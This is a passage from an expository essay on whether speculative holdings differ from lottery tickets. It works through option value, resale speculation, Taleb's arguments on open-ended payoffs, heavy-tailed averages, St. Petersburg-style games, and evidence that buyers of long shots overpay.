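| Bitcoin | At no set time | At any time, by selling | Continuously |

Holders can easily mistake a new price for news about the asset. They can't tell from a sharp fall in Bitcoin's price alone whether anyone has broken its encryption or whether sellers will ever adopt it as money. The valve's owner might instead hear about factory trials for years without anyone offering to buy a $2 stake.

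### The value of deciding later

Suppose a company can spend $100 next year on a new technology, which will be worth $160 with probability p and otherwise $60. The company could sign a binding contract today. Alternatively, it could acquire a right to decide next year, when it will know what the technology is worth. (Interest would complicate the sums, so this example ignores it.)

The binding contract gains $60 if the technology succeeds and loses $40 if it doesn't, so its expected value is

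60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40

The commit-now value is the expected value of an opportunity to someone who must decide today and can't change the decision. A company that waits will spend the $100 only if the technology succeeds, so waiting is worth 60p. That is 40(1 − p) more than the commit-now value, which is the $40 loss multiplied by the probability that the technology fails.

| p | Commit now | Decline now | Wait, then decide | Gain over the better immediate choice |
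|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −$10 | $0 | $18 | $18 |
| 0.4 | $0 | $0 | $24 | $24 |
| 0.5 | $10 | $0 | $30 | $20 |
| 0.7 | $30 | $0 | $42 | $12 |

If the evidence shows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7, the contract is worth between −$10 and $30, so the company can't tell whether to sign it. The right to wait is worth between $18 and $42. Its minimum is $28 higher than the contract's, even though the company knows no more about the odds.

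Waiting never does worse on average than deciding now, provided that it costs nothing. If A and B are the payoffs of two possible actions, then

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

where E stands for the average. On the left, the holder learns the outcome and then takes the better action. On the right, she picks whichever action has the better average before learning anything. Whatever happens, the better of A and B pays at least as much as A and at least as much as B, so its average can't be below the average of either one. The two sides are equal when a single action is best, or tied for best, in every outcome.

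The inequality holds at every probability, so the holder can be sure, without knowing any odds, that the minimum expected value of a free right to wait is at least as high as that of any plan she could fix today. That minimum isn't guaranteed to be positive, because if p might be zero, the right to build the technology might be worth nothing.

The company should buy the right at a price of $10, which is below the minimum, and refuse it at $50, which is above the maximum. At $25 the decision depends on whether p is above about 42%, so the company faces the same problem as the buyer deciding whether the valve stake is worth $2.

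Imperfect news makes the right less valuable. Suppose the company never learns the exact outcome before deciding, but sees a trial that gives the correct answer four times out of five. If it builds only after a good trial, its expected value is

0.8 × 60p − 0.2 × 40(1 − p) = 56p − 8

which gives a minimum of $8.80. If the trial is right only three times out of five, then at p = 0.3 the company would lose 40 cents on average by building after a good result. It should therefore decline whatever the trial shows, and the minimum falls to zero. The trial still provides information, but at that probability the information is too weak to change the decision.

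### News that the holder won't use

The $18 minimum assumes that the company will cancel the project if the technology turns out to be worth $60. If its managers would build it regardless, the right to wait is worth 100p − 40 to them, the same as the binding contract. If they would never build it, the right is worth nothing. Fisher (1997) makes the same point in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*: postponing a decision helps only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to change course.

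So the years of news that the valve's owner receives don't make her stake more valuable than a ticket with the same expected value. She would need a decision to make, such as whether to put in more money after a trial. (Patent renewals and staged investments in start-ups provide decisions of this kind.)

A passive shareholder can still benefit from other people's decisions. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that opportunities to invest and grow later make up a substantial part of most firms' market value. If a start-up's managers drop bad projects and expand good ones, each share is worth more. But the share's expected value already includes that benefit, so adding a premium for "optionality" would count it twice. The benefit also depends on the managers, who may prefer to keep a failing project alive.

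### Wilderness and widget factories

Economists have applied this reasoning to wilderness as well as to business. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article of the same year, considered irreversible decisions. The OECD credits them with the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying such a decision.

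In Fisher's basic version, a landowner can develop a piece of land this year or next. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land this year can still choose next year whether to develop it, after learning what each option is worth. The quasi-option value is the gap between the two sides of the inequality above, applied to next year's choice. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, ignored this gap by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages.

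Pindyck gives an example in which waiting has a cost. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further expense. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Build now | $300 |
| Build next year, whatever the price | $273 |
| Wait, and build only if the price rises | $386 |

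Pindyck calculates the first and last of these values, and the middle one follows from the same figures. Postponing the factory for a year but building it whatever happens to the price lowers its value by $27, because the owner loses a $100 widget and saves only $73 in today's money by paying the $800 a year later. All the benefit of waiting comes from the freedom to cancel if the price falls, which adds about $114.

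The example also helps with a disagreement about whether two measures of the value of waiting are the same. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* measures the value of an option to postpone as the value of the best plan that allows waiting minus the value of the best immediate decision, which here is $386 − $300 = $86. Fisher argued that this was the same as quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, defines quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure as the net value of waiting. The factory example supports Traeger, since quasi-option value is $114 and Dixit and Pindyck's measure is $86. An owner deciding whether to wait should use the $86, because it accounts for the lost widget.

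If the factory cost less than $642, the owner in Pindyck's example should build at once, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a fall in price. Some owners can't wait at all, because a rival may be about to enter a market with room for only one firm, or a patent may be about to expire.

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that, under reasonable assumptions, it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are worth twice its cost. Their 1982 working paper shows where this comes from. The present value of the benefits drifts up or down at random, and the right to invest never expires. McDonald and Siegel first find the number b, greater than 1, that solves

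½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = ρ

Here σ² measures how much the value of the benefits fluctuates in a year, α is its average yearly growth and ρ is the discount rate. The owner should invest once the benefits reach b/(b − 1) times the cost. With σ² = 0.02, α = 0 and ρ = 0.02, b is 2, so the benefits must reach twice the cost.

If benefits and cost are equal today, the commit-now value is zero, but the right to invest at any time is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost. If the benefits tend to shrink by 5% a year, the right is still worth 6.3 cents. By the same method, a 5% yearly chance that a rival's invention suddenly makes the project worthless would reduce the 25 cents to about 14.

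These amounts would be smaller for a patent, because it expires, and zero for an investment whose cost the owner could always recover in full, since she could invest immediately and undo it later. The formula also requires the growth rate and the size of the fluctuations, which nobody knows for an untried device. An inventor can conclude from the inequality that a free right to wait can't make her worse off, but she needs evidence about the odds to work out how much to pay for a right to wait.

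### Merton's floor

One result in finance does give a minimum in dollars without any odds. Merton (1973), in *Theory of Rational Option Pricing*, deduced limits on option prices from the assumption that investors prefer more to less. For a call option, which is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, on a share that pays no dividends before the option ends, the lower limit is

call price ≥ max(0, S − Ke^(−rT))

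S is today's share price, K is the fixed price, r is the interest rate and T is the number of years until the option ends. The term Ke^(−rT) is the amount that would grow to K by then.

In a classroom exercise from Dybvig (2004), *Derivative Securities*, shares in an imaginary start-up cost $55. The right to buy one for $55 a year from now costs $18, and money earns 10% a year. Since $50 today will grow to $55 by then, the right is worth at least $55 − $50 = $5 today.

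To see why, suppose the option cost only $3. A trader could borrow a share and sell it for $55, buy the option for $3, lend out $50 at 10% and keep the remaining $2. A year later the loan would bring in $55. The trader would use that money to buy a share through the option, then return the share to its owner. The $2 would be profit whatever had happened to the start-up. Traders would keep doing this until the option cost at least $5.

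The trader in this argument always uses the option, even if the share has fallen to $1. The floor is therefore the value, at market prices, of committing now to use the option, or zero if that value is negative. Here the floor is $5, and the other $13 of the option's $18 price pays for the freedom to decline.

Dybvig calls the floor "distribution-free", meaning it doesn't depend on the chances of different share prices. But it relies on being able to sell a share for $55 today, and that price already includes other investors' opinions about the start-up's chances. Nobody can borrow and sell shares in the valve, so its owner has no such floor.

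The floor also disappears for options that are unlikely to pay off. If the fixed price were $70 instead of $55, the buyer would need to set aside about $64 today to buy a share now worth $55, and the formula would give zero. Such an option can be worth buying, but someone has to estimate the chance that the share will rise far enough.

Merton also proved that the holder of a call on a share without dividends should never use it early. By waiting, she earns interest on the money she would have spent on the share and stays protected if its price falls. The lecture notes *More on European Options* (2014), from Imperial College London, give a practical exception. A manufacturer with an option on copper may be right to use it after six months if its factory is running low on the metal. Like the owner of the widget factory, it would lose business by waiting.

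### Selling to someone more optimistic

Most owners of shares and coins can sell them, but can't build, cancel or expand anything. The value of a right to resell, unlike that of a right to a refund, depends on what other people will pay.

In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Harrison and Kreps (1978) say that investors behave speculatively if the right to resell a share makes them willing to pay more for it than they would if they had to keep it forever. Their example has two groups of investors and a share that pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing in each period. Both groups value $1 in the next period at 75 cents today, but they disagree about the chance of a dividend. After a period with no dividend, group 1 thinks the chance of a dividend in the next period is 1/2, and group 2 thinks it is 1/3. After a period with a dividend, group 1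 thinks the chance is 1/3, and group 2 thinks it is 3/4.

| Latest dividend | Value to group 1 if kept for ever | Value to group 2 if kept for ever | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| $1 | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

(Harrison and Kreps print the last price as 2.04, but their exact figure, 27/13, is 2.08.)

The price is always higher than either group's estimate of what the share is worth to keep. After a period with no dividend, group 1 buys because its members expect a dividend soon and know that group 2 will then pay more than they think the share is worth. Buying the share and selling it to group 2 after a dividend would be worth $1.75 to group 1 even if group 2 paid only $1.91, its own estimate of the value of keeping the share. Group 2 can similarly plan to sell back to group 1 when the dividends stop. Each group's plan raises the price the other is willing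 to pay, until the prices settle at $1.85 and $2.08.

This requires lasting disagreement. It also requires that nobody can sell borrowed shares to bet on a fall, since pessimists could otherwise push the price down. Harrison and Kreps also assume that all investors correctly foresee the price in every future situation, which they call a "heroic assumption".

Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, attribute the disagreement to overconfidence, meaning that people think their information is more accurate than it is. An owner then has an option to sell whenever someone else becomes more optimistic, and the new owner gets the same option. They find that even small disagreements can produce a large bubble, with heavy trading and sharp price swings.

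Internet shares in 1998–2000 motivated Scheinkman and Xiong's 2002 draft. These shares at times made up 20% of the money traded in US shares, but never more than 6% of the market's value. In that draft, they estimated that a tax of just over 1% on trades would shrink the bubble by only about 10%. Owners would trade much less often, but they would wait for bigger disagreements and make more on each sale.

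The right to resell therefore has value to an owner who uses it, but it doesn't give a buyer in Harrison and Kreps's market a minimum expected value above the price. A member of group 1 who pays $1.85 after a period with no dividend expects $1.33 from keeping the share. If group 2 disappeared and everyone left shared her view of the odds, the share would be worth only that $1.33, so she has to rely on future buyers disagreeing with her to justify the price.

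Resale profits also don't show that investors as a whole do well. If group 1 is right about the odds, a group 2 investor who pays $2.08 and sells one period later gets back only $1.69 on average in today's money, including any dividend.

If resale value has pushed up a coin's price, buyers who promise never to sell are paying for a right to resell that they don't intend to use. They can still be right to buy if they think the coin is worth its price to keep, but they can't also cite their freedom to sell as a reason to buy.

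### A lottery ticket with a late draw

We can separate the date of the draw from the right to act by changing one feature at a time. If the draw for the original $2 ticket, with its $1 million prize, takes place at an unannounced time in the next ten years, the holder still has nothing to decide.

If the draw is equally likely to come at the end of any of the ten years, and each year's delay reduces the value of money by 4%, the ticket is worth about 80 cents instead of $1. A buyer who refused the ordinary ticket at $2 should refuse this one too. At 90 cents, she should buy the ordinary ticket but refuse the late one. If the lottery raises the late prize to about $1.24 million, the late ticket is worth $1 again, and she should buy it at 90 cents. The date therefore affects her decision only by changing the expected value.

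Some people also care about when they learn the outcome. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, developed a theory of choice for people who distinguish between gambles by when the uncertainty ends. For example, two lottery tickets might have the same odds and the same prize, payable in ten years, but one is drawn on Saturday and the other just before payment. An impatient person might prefer the first, and someone who enjoys hoping might prefer the second. A rule based only on payoffs can't explain either preference, because the payoffs are the same.

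Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, distinguish this taste from the practical benefit of learning about one's income early enough to plan. A lottery winner who finds out on Saturday could change careers or save less for retirement, so the early draw has the same kind of value for her as news about widget prices has for a factory owner.

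It is unclear how much people value learning outcomes early for its own sake. Kubler and colleagues report that one widely used economic model implies people would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to settle all uncertainty early, even if they could do nothing with the knowledge, which seems far too high. They also cite an experiment in which roughly 40% of subjects did not care when they found out.

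Someone who enjoys years of suspense has a reason to prefer the valve stake to Saturday's ticket. But the late lottery ticket would provide the same suspense, so this preference doesn't support the claim that the valve stake is an option.

### A lottery ticket with a refund

Now suppose the holder has a decision to make. The lottery draws six digits, and a ticket wins $1 million if it matches all of them in order. The lottery announces the first three digits on Thursday and the rest on Saturday. Between the two announcements, the holder may return the ticket for 50 cents.

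There is a 99.9% chance that the first three digits won't all match. The ticket is then worthless, and the holder should return it. If they do match, the chance of winning rises to 1 in 1,000, so the ticket is worth $1,000 and she should keep it. Its expected value on the day of purchase is

0.999 × $0.50 + 0.001 × $1,000 ≈ $1.50

The refund adds about 50 cents to the ticket's $1 value, but only for a buyer who checks Thursday's numbers and returns a losing ticket.

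At $2, even the careful buyer should refuse. A refund slightly above $1 would change that, but the refund alone would then be worth about as much as the original ticket, so it would be hard to tell whether she valued the money or the decision. A price of $1.25 makes the test cleaner. She should refuse the ordinary ticket and accept the one with the 50-cent refund. If the lottery then cuts the prize to $500,500, the expected value of the refundable ticket falls back to $1. She still has the same decision to make on Thursday, but she would lose 25 cents on average, so she should refuse. The right to return the ticket mattered because it raised the expected value.

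The refund makes the ticket an option, because its holder has a right to abandon it before the draw, even though the lottery still picks the winner by chance at published odds. Owners who say that an option differs from a lottery ticket are right, but a buyer can't tell from that difference whether $1.25 is a good price.

Suppose that, instead of offering a refund, the lottery lets holders sell their tickets on Friday. If buyers understand the odds, a ticket that failed on Thursday sells for nothing and one that matched three digits sells for $1,000. The holder gets the same on average whether she sells or keeps her ticket, so the right to sell adds nothing to the $1 expected value. If someone will pay $1,500 for a ticket that matched three digits, the right to sell adds 50 cents, because the holder has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting an extra $500. That $500 comes entirely from the buyer,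 who has overpaid.

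## Does an open-ended payoff make the difference?

A later draw or a refund changed the decision to buy the $2 ticket only by changing the ticket's expected value. The remaining difference between lottery tickets and speculative holdings is that a lottery's prize is known in advance, while nobody can say how much a successful invention or currency might eventually be worth.

Taleb has argued for years that an open-ended payoff matters. In the *Glossary* of his 2007 book *The Black Swan*, he calls it the "lottery-ticket fallacy" to compare collecting "positive Black Swans", rare surprises that bring very large gains, with collecting lottery tickets. His full explanation is "Lottery tickets are not scalable." A winning ticket pays only the stated prize.

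Taleb (2012) gives a fuller answer in a later essay, *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*. He recommends funding many small, uncertain research projects, and replies to critics who compared this to buying lottery tickets. He agrees that lottery tickets cost too much because people overpay for long odds, a tendency called long-shot bias. But he calls lotteries "sterilized randomness, constructed and sold by humans", and argues that the bias occurs only in artificial bets with a known upper limit. According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Antifragile*, his book of the same year argues that people are right to reject lotteries and casinos as too expensive, but wrong to reject every other long shot for the same reason.

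### The chance of success and its size

Suppose X is what a company will eventually be worth, and K is some target. A yes-or-no bet pays $1 if X reaches K and nothing otherwise. An open-ended bet pays the amount by which X exceeds K, or nothing if X falls short. Their expected values are

yes-or-no bet: P(X ≥ K)

open-ended bet: E[max(X − K, 0)]

A yes-or-no bet depends only on the chance of success, while an open-ended bet also depends on how large the success is. Taleb (2019) classes lotteries as yes-or-no bets in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. A lottery with several fixed prizes still fits this class because it is a bundle of yes-or-no bets.

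Confusing the two can be expensive. Taleb's *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions* gives the example of Morgan Stanley, which correctly predicted the subprime mortgage crisis but had arranged its bets to profit from a small fall in prices. The fall was much larger, and the bank lost billions.

An open-ended bet can become more valuable even as success becomes rarer. One company might have a 1% chance of being worth $200 and another a 0.1% chance of being worth $2,000, with both otherwise worthless. Each is worth $2 on average. The second is a tenth as likely to reach $100, but its average excess over $100 is $1.90, compared with $1 for the first.

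Taleb shows the same effect with a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that economists often use for asset prices. The table applies his formulas to a company worth $100 on average, where σ measures how uncertain its value is.

| σ | Average value | Chance of exceeding $100 | Average excess over $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 30.9% | $38 |
| 2 | $100 | 15.9% | $68 |
| 4 | $100 | 2.3% | $95 |

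He compares this to venture capital, where riskier projects succeed less often but pay more when they do. He adds that the expected payoff can grow without limit while the chance of success falls to zero. That doesn't follow from this example, because the average excess here can never be more than $100. The extra uncertainty helps only someone with a right to buy the company for $100. It doesn't help someone who owns the company, since the company is worth $100 on average in every row.

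Fatter tails, meaning more frequent extreme outcomes, can make success rarer or more common, depending on how high the target is. Taleb replaces a bell curve with an equal mix of a wider and a narrower curve that has the same overall spread. If their variances are 1.8 and 0.2 times the original, the chance of ending more than one standard deviation above average falls from 15.9% to 12.0%, while the average excess over that level, counting lower outcomes as zero, rises by about 8%. But the chance of ending more than three standard deviations above average rises from 0.13% to 0.63%.

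### What a cap removes

A Pareto distribution makes it easy to see how much an upper limit matters. Suppose a holding always pays at least $1, and the chance that it pays more than x dollars is

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

The number α is called the tail exponent. The smaller it is, the more often very large payoffs occur. If α is above 1, the average payoff is α/(α − 1) dollars. If the holding can pay at most c dollars, the average falls to

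1 + (1 − c^(1−α))/(α − 1)

| Largest possible payoff | Average if α = 1.1 | Average if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4.69 | $1.99 |
| $1,000 | $5.99 | $2.00 |
| $1 million | $8.49 | $2.00 |
| No limit | $11.00 | $2.00 |

A $1,000 cap cuts the average payoff by almost half when the exponent is 1.1, although only about one holding in 2,000 would have paid more than $1,000. When the exponent is 2, the same cap lowers the average by a tenth of a cent. So an owner who says a payoff has no upper limit also needs evidence that the tail is heavy.

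An exponent of 1.1 is not absurd for research. Taleb suggests that one trial in 1,000 can produce half of all gains, and in a Pareto distribution with this exponent, the best 0.1% of holdings produce 53%. Most holdings would still be disappointing, since half would pay less than $1.88.

No real payoff is unlimited, but a very remote limit makes little difference. Capping payoffs at $300 trillion, Finney's highest figure for the world's household wealth, would lower the $11 average by about 36 cents. Taleb reasonably treats such payoffs as open-ended.

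Heavy tails can also make the one-scenario bound very low. This bound multiplies the lowest chance of success by the smallest payoff that counts as success. With a tail exponent of 1.1, holdings that pay more than $1,000 pay $11,000 on average, and those that pay more than $1 million pay $11 million on average. Because the bound counts every success at the smallest payoff, it includes only one eleventh of what successes contribute to the expected payoff. Taleb criticises economists for treating this product as the expected payoff, but it is still a valid minimum.

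### Estimating a minimum from past outcomes

Suppose a buyer doesn't know that the true average payoff is $11 and estimates it from a record of 1,000 past holdings from the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1. There is a 61% chance that none of them paid more than $1,000. Records with no payoff above $1,000 average about $5.49 per holding, so the buyer's estimate will usually be about half the true average.

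The opposite error is rarer but can be much bigger. A single payoff of $100,000 would add $100 to the record's average. Only about one record in 300 would contain a payoff that large, but people are more likely to study a field after it has produced a spectacular success. A simple average of past payoffs is therefore not a safe minimum.

The buyer could instead estimate the tail exponent and calculate the average from it, but a small error in the exponent can change the result enormously. In an example from Taleb, an exponent of about 1.23 gives a 2% chance of a payoff above $24.20. Lowering the exponent to about 1.01 doubles that chance to 4% and makes payoffs above $24.20 contribute about 37 times as much to the average. A buyer who knows the chance of such a payoff to within a factor of two may therefore still have very little idea of the expected value.

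It is safer to cap each past payoff before averaging. If the buyer counts every payoff above $100 as exactly $100, the true average is $4.69. The average from 1,000 holdings would usually be within about 70 cents of that, because no single holding could add more than 10 cents. She could then defend a minimum of about $4 without knowing the exponent or whether the payoffs have an upper limit. (She would still have to assume that future holdings will resemble past ones and that the record includes the failures.)

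This minimum would be the same if the holdings really could pay no more than $100. The open-ended part of the payoff greatly raises the maximum expected value, but a record of past outcomes rarely contains enough huge successes to support a higher minimum.

### Convexity and its price

Taleb relies on convexity as well as the missing upper limit. A payoff is convex if a good surprise brings a larger gain than the loss from an equally large bad surprise. One of his examples is a cook who adds a spice to hummus and keeps the new recipe only if it tastes better. Suppose each new recipe is equally likely to be worth $10 more or $10 less than the old one. The cook then gains $5 on average. If the difference is $20 either way, the average gain is $10. The cook benefits from greater uncertainty without knowing more about spices, for the same reason that a company benefits from deciding later.

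An open-ended payoff doesn't have to be convex. The owner of 1% of a company gains $1 when its value rises by $100 and loses $1 when it falls by $100, however high the value might go. (Limited liability does make the payoff convex near bankruptcy, because shareholders don't have to cover the company's debts.)

Critics reply that buyers can pay too much for convexity. The company in the last row of the lognormal table has a 2.3% chance of exceeding $100, and a right to buy it for $100 is worth about $95. That right is worth buying at $50 but not at $120. If many people enjoy the chance of a huge gain, they may bid the price above the expected value, as they do with lottery tickets. Critics add that unknown odds and unlimited payoffs don't protect buyers from overpaying. Internet business schemes often offer both, and many are frauds.

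Taleb accepts that long-shot bias exists in lotteries, but fairly objects to extending it to convex financial payoffs, because the evidence comes from bets with fixed prizes. When the payoff is open-ended, a buyer can overestimate the probability of a large payoff and still underestimate the expected payoff. Suppose a Pareto holding with an exponent of 1.1 has a 0.05% chance of paying more than $1,000, and a buyer thinks the chance is 0.1%. If she counts each such success as worth only $1,000, she values that part of the holding at $1, when it is really worth about $5.50.

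But the lack of a proven bias doesn't show that open-ended holdings are cheap. Taleb's one piece of positive evidence is that banks have lost money by betting against long shots. This suggests that banks sometimes charge too little to take on the risk of rare disasters. It is much weaker evidence that founders charge too little for shares in their companies. The returns buyers have earned on such shares would be better evidence.

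His argument works best for people who do the research themselves. He points out that the buyer of a financial option pays a fee to a seller, whereas a discovery doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. He calls research a "free option". The cook pays only for the spice, but the price of a $2 stake in the valve may already include the chance of an enormous success.

Taleb also recommends dividing the money equally among as many trials as possible, because nobody knows which one will succeed. Adam Smith, by contrast, wrote that anyone who buys every ticket in a lottery will "lose for certain", and that each extra ticket brings the buyer closer to that certainty (quoted in Econlib's *Adam Smith on Lotteries*).

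Smith's argument depends on the price of the tickets, not on the prizes being fixed. It fails when earlier players have built up a jackpot, as the syndicates in Virginia and Texas found. Open-ended holdings can also cost more than their expected value. At $12 each, the Pareto holdings with an average payoff of $11 would lose the buyer an average of $1 each, so buying more would increase the expected loss. At $8 each, they would gain an average of $3 each, but someone who bought 1,000 would still probably lose money, because so much of the average comes from a few large payoffs that the buyer may never receive.

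### Infinite and undefined expected values

If the tail exponent is 1 or less, the Pareto holding has an infinite average payoff. The best-known example of an infinite expected value is a coin game described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. The player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if this takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value:

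(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The total is infinite, although the player has a 75% chance of winning no more than $4.

A minimum still makes sense here. A version of the game that ends without a prize after ten tails in a row has an expected value of $10, and one that ends after twenty has an expected value of $20. The full game always pays at least as much as these shortened versions, so both figures are minimums for its expected value. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover conclude that the game is worth any finite price.

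A real seller couldn't pay the largest prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey said that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because no bank has unlimited money. Raising the most the seller can pay from $1 million to $300 trillion raises the game's expected value only from about $21 to about $49.

The mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested another kind of limit in 1728, arguing that twenty million coins are no more useful to a sensible person than ten million. For someone who agrees, even a payoff that is unlimited in money has limited value to its owner.

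Doubting the seller doesn't completely remove the problem because, as Hájek and Michael Smithson point out, any chance above zero that the unlimited promise is genuine still gives an infinite expected value. A buyer could use this reasoning to justify any price for the valve stake, but she could also use it to justify any price for a lottery ticket, by allowing a tiny chance that the lottery will offer the coin game as a bonus prize. She therefore can't use infinite expected values to choose between the two.

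She can sometimes compare such games directly. The Petrograd game, for example, pays $1 more than the original for every possible number of flips. Both games have infinite expected value, but Petrograd is clearly better by $1. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's rule gives this answer by averaging the differences between the payoffs, much like the test for whether one bet beats another at every probability.

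Unlimited losses cause a worse problem. Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations* (2004), describe the Pasadena game, in which a player again flips a coin until it lands heads. If this takes an odd number of flips, n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars. If n is even, the player pays 2ⁿ/n dollars. The expected value is then

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The terms add up to about 69 cents in this order. In a different order, they can add up to 35 cents or any other amount, including plus or minus infinity. The rules of the game don't determine which order is right, so the game has no ordinary expected value.

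The philosopher Kenny Easwaran defends 69 cents as a fair price, because the average result over a large, fixed number of games will almost certainly be close to it. But 69 cents is not a minimum. If the player's winnings were capped but the losses weren't, the expected value would be minus infinity.

This can't happen to someone who owns a share or a coin outright, because they can lose only what they paid for it. The one-scenario bound therefore still gives a valid minimum for them.

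### A lottery ticket with an uncapped prize

The economist Robert Aumann saw nothing odd about a lottery ticket with an open-ended payoff. In a 1977 comment on the St Petersburg game, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that a "lottery ticket" might lead to climbing a mountain or to "research with possibly spectacular results".

Suppose the lottery keeps the one-in-a-million chance of winning but removes the upper limit on the prize. After the draw, a machine picks the winner's prize from a Pareto distribution. The lottery publishes the smallest prize and the tail exponent, and can pay whatever the machine picks unless the table states a limit.

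| Prize | Average prize | Expected value of the ticket | Decision at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $1 million | $1 million | $1 | Refuse |
| At least $90,909, exponent 1.1 | $1 million | $1 | Refuse |
| At least $1 million, exponent 1.1 | $11 million | $11 | Buy |
| At least $1 million, exponent 1.1, limit of $1 billion | $5.99 million | $5.99 | Buy |
| At least $1 million, exponent 2 | $2 million | $2 | Either |

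The ticket with a smallest prize of $90,909 has no upper limit on its prize, but it is worth the same as the ordinary ticket, and the buyer should refuse both at $2. Half of the unlimited ticket's winners would receive less than about $171,000. When the smallest prize is $1 million, removing the upper limit can make the ticket worth buying, but only because it raises the expected value. The version with a $1 billion limit is also worth buying.

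If the lottery promises at least $1 million but doesn't publish the exponent, the ticket's minimum expected value is $1, the same as for the ordinary ticket, but its expected value has no upper limit. It is worth more than $2 only if the exponent is below 2. At a price of $2, a buyer who chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value should keep her money, while interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility allow either choice. Under all four rules, she should reject the ordinary ticket at $2. At 90 cents, either ticket is worth buying, whatever the exponent.

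## What have buyers of long shots earned?

Taleb's argument for open-ended long shots works only if buyers can get them for less than their expected value. The results of people who bought many long shots can show whether this happens, provided the record includes the failures.

### A taste for lopsided payoffs

One economic theory predicts that these buyers will do badly. Barberis and Huang (2008), in *Stocks as Lotteries*, showed that a taste for skewness can push the price of a holding above its expected value. (Skewness is lopsidedness, which here means many small losses and a few very large gains.) Their investors follow cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In this model, people give small chances of extreme outcomes more weight than the odds justify. If the best possible outcome has probability P, its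 weight is

w(P) = P^δ / (P^δ + (1 − P)^δ)^(1/δ)

A δ of 1 means no distortion, and Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ from experiments at 0.65. At that value, a 0.1% chance gets a weight of 1.1%, and a 9% chance gets about 17%. Barberis and Huang treat these weights as tastes, not as mistakes about the odds. Someone who prefers a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 to a certain $5 may know the odds exactly.

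In an example from their 2007 working paper, expressed in dollars, a security has a 9% chance of paying $10 and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected value is 90 cents. A safe investment earns 2%, so a buyer who cared only about the average return would pay 88 cents. In the model, the price settles at 92.5 cents. At that price, the buyer loses 2.7% on average, 4.7 percentage points worse than the safe investment.

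All the investors in the example have the same tastes, but some hold none of the security and others put 8.6 cents into it for every dollar they have in ordinary shares. A tiny holding would lower their average return without giving them a real chance of becoming much richer, so they buy either a lot or nothing. They also prefer one such security to a mixture of several, because spreading the money would remove the lopsided returns they are paying for.

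The overpricing appears only when the payoff is very lopsided. If the chance of the $10 payoff is above 10.5%, the security earns the same average return as safe money. The result also depends on loss aversion, the ratio of the pain of a loss to the pleasure of an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated this ratio at 2.25, and the overpricing disappears above 2.48. Because the margin is narrow, the model shows only that buyers could overpay for long shots, not that they usually do.

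There is some direct evidence that real investors have such tastes, though what they earned is a separate question. *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (2023) reports a survey in which several thousand Americans valued a series of simple lotteries. Their answers helped to explain who held poorly diversified portfolios and lottery-type shares.

### Stock options

Boyer and Vorkink (2014), in *Stock Options as Lotteries*, sorted options on individual companies' shares into portfolios by how lopsided their payoffs were likely to be. The more lopsided portfolios earned 10% to 50% a week less, even after adjusting for risk. LeCompte's *Sell Lottery Tickets for (Their) Fun and (Your) Profit?* summarises an earlier draft, which used data from 1996 to 2009 and divided the options into five groups. The differences in return were largest for options about to expire.

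The gap of 50% a week is between buyers of the most lopsided options and buyers of other options, so it doesn't mean that the first group lost half their money each week. It also doesn't prove that the sellers were exploiting anyone. Boyer and Vorkink suggest that the premium compensates dealers for risks they can't pass on. But the dealers' risk doesn't give a buyer who only wants money any more reason to pay a high price.

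Buyers can lose more to trading costs than on the bets themselves. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) cites research by Bryzgalova and colleagues on small investors who traded US options between November 2019 and June 2021. These investors lost about $2.1 billion on their trades and another $6.4 billion in trading costs. They traded mainly options that expired in less than a week. The figures cover all their option trades, not just long shots, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss came from a taste for lopsided payoffs.

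*Hard to Fool* (2026) looks at selling even shorter-term bets, options that expired on the day of the trade. The options were on SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In the main version, the seller took a small payment and covered any fall in SPY between 5 and 10 points below its current price. The seller made a profit on about 95% of days. After trading costs, the average daily profit was 0.56% of the largest possible payout in one test period and 0.72% in another, so buyers, who were betting on a sudden fall, overpaid on average.

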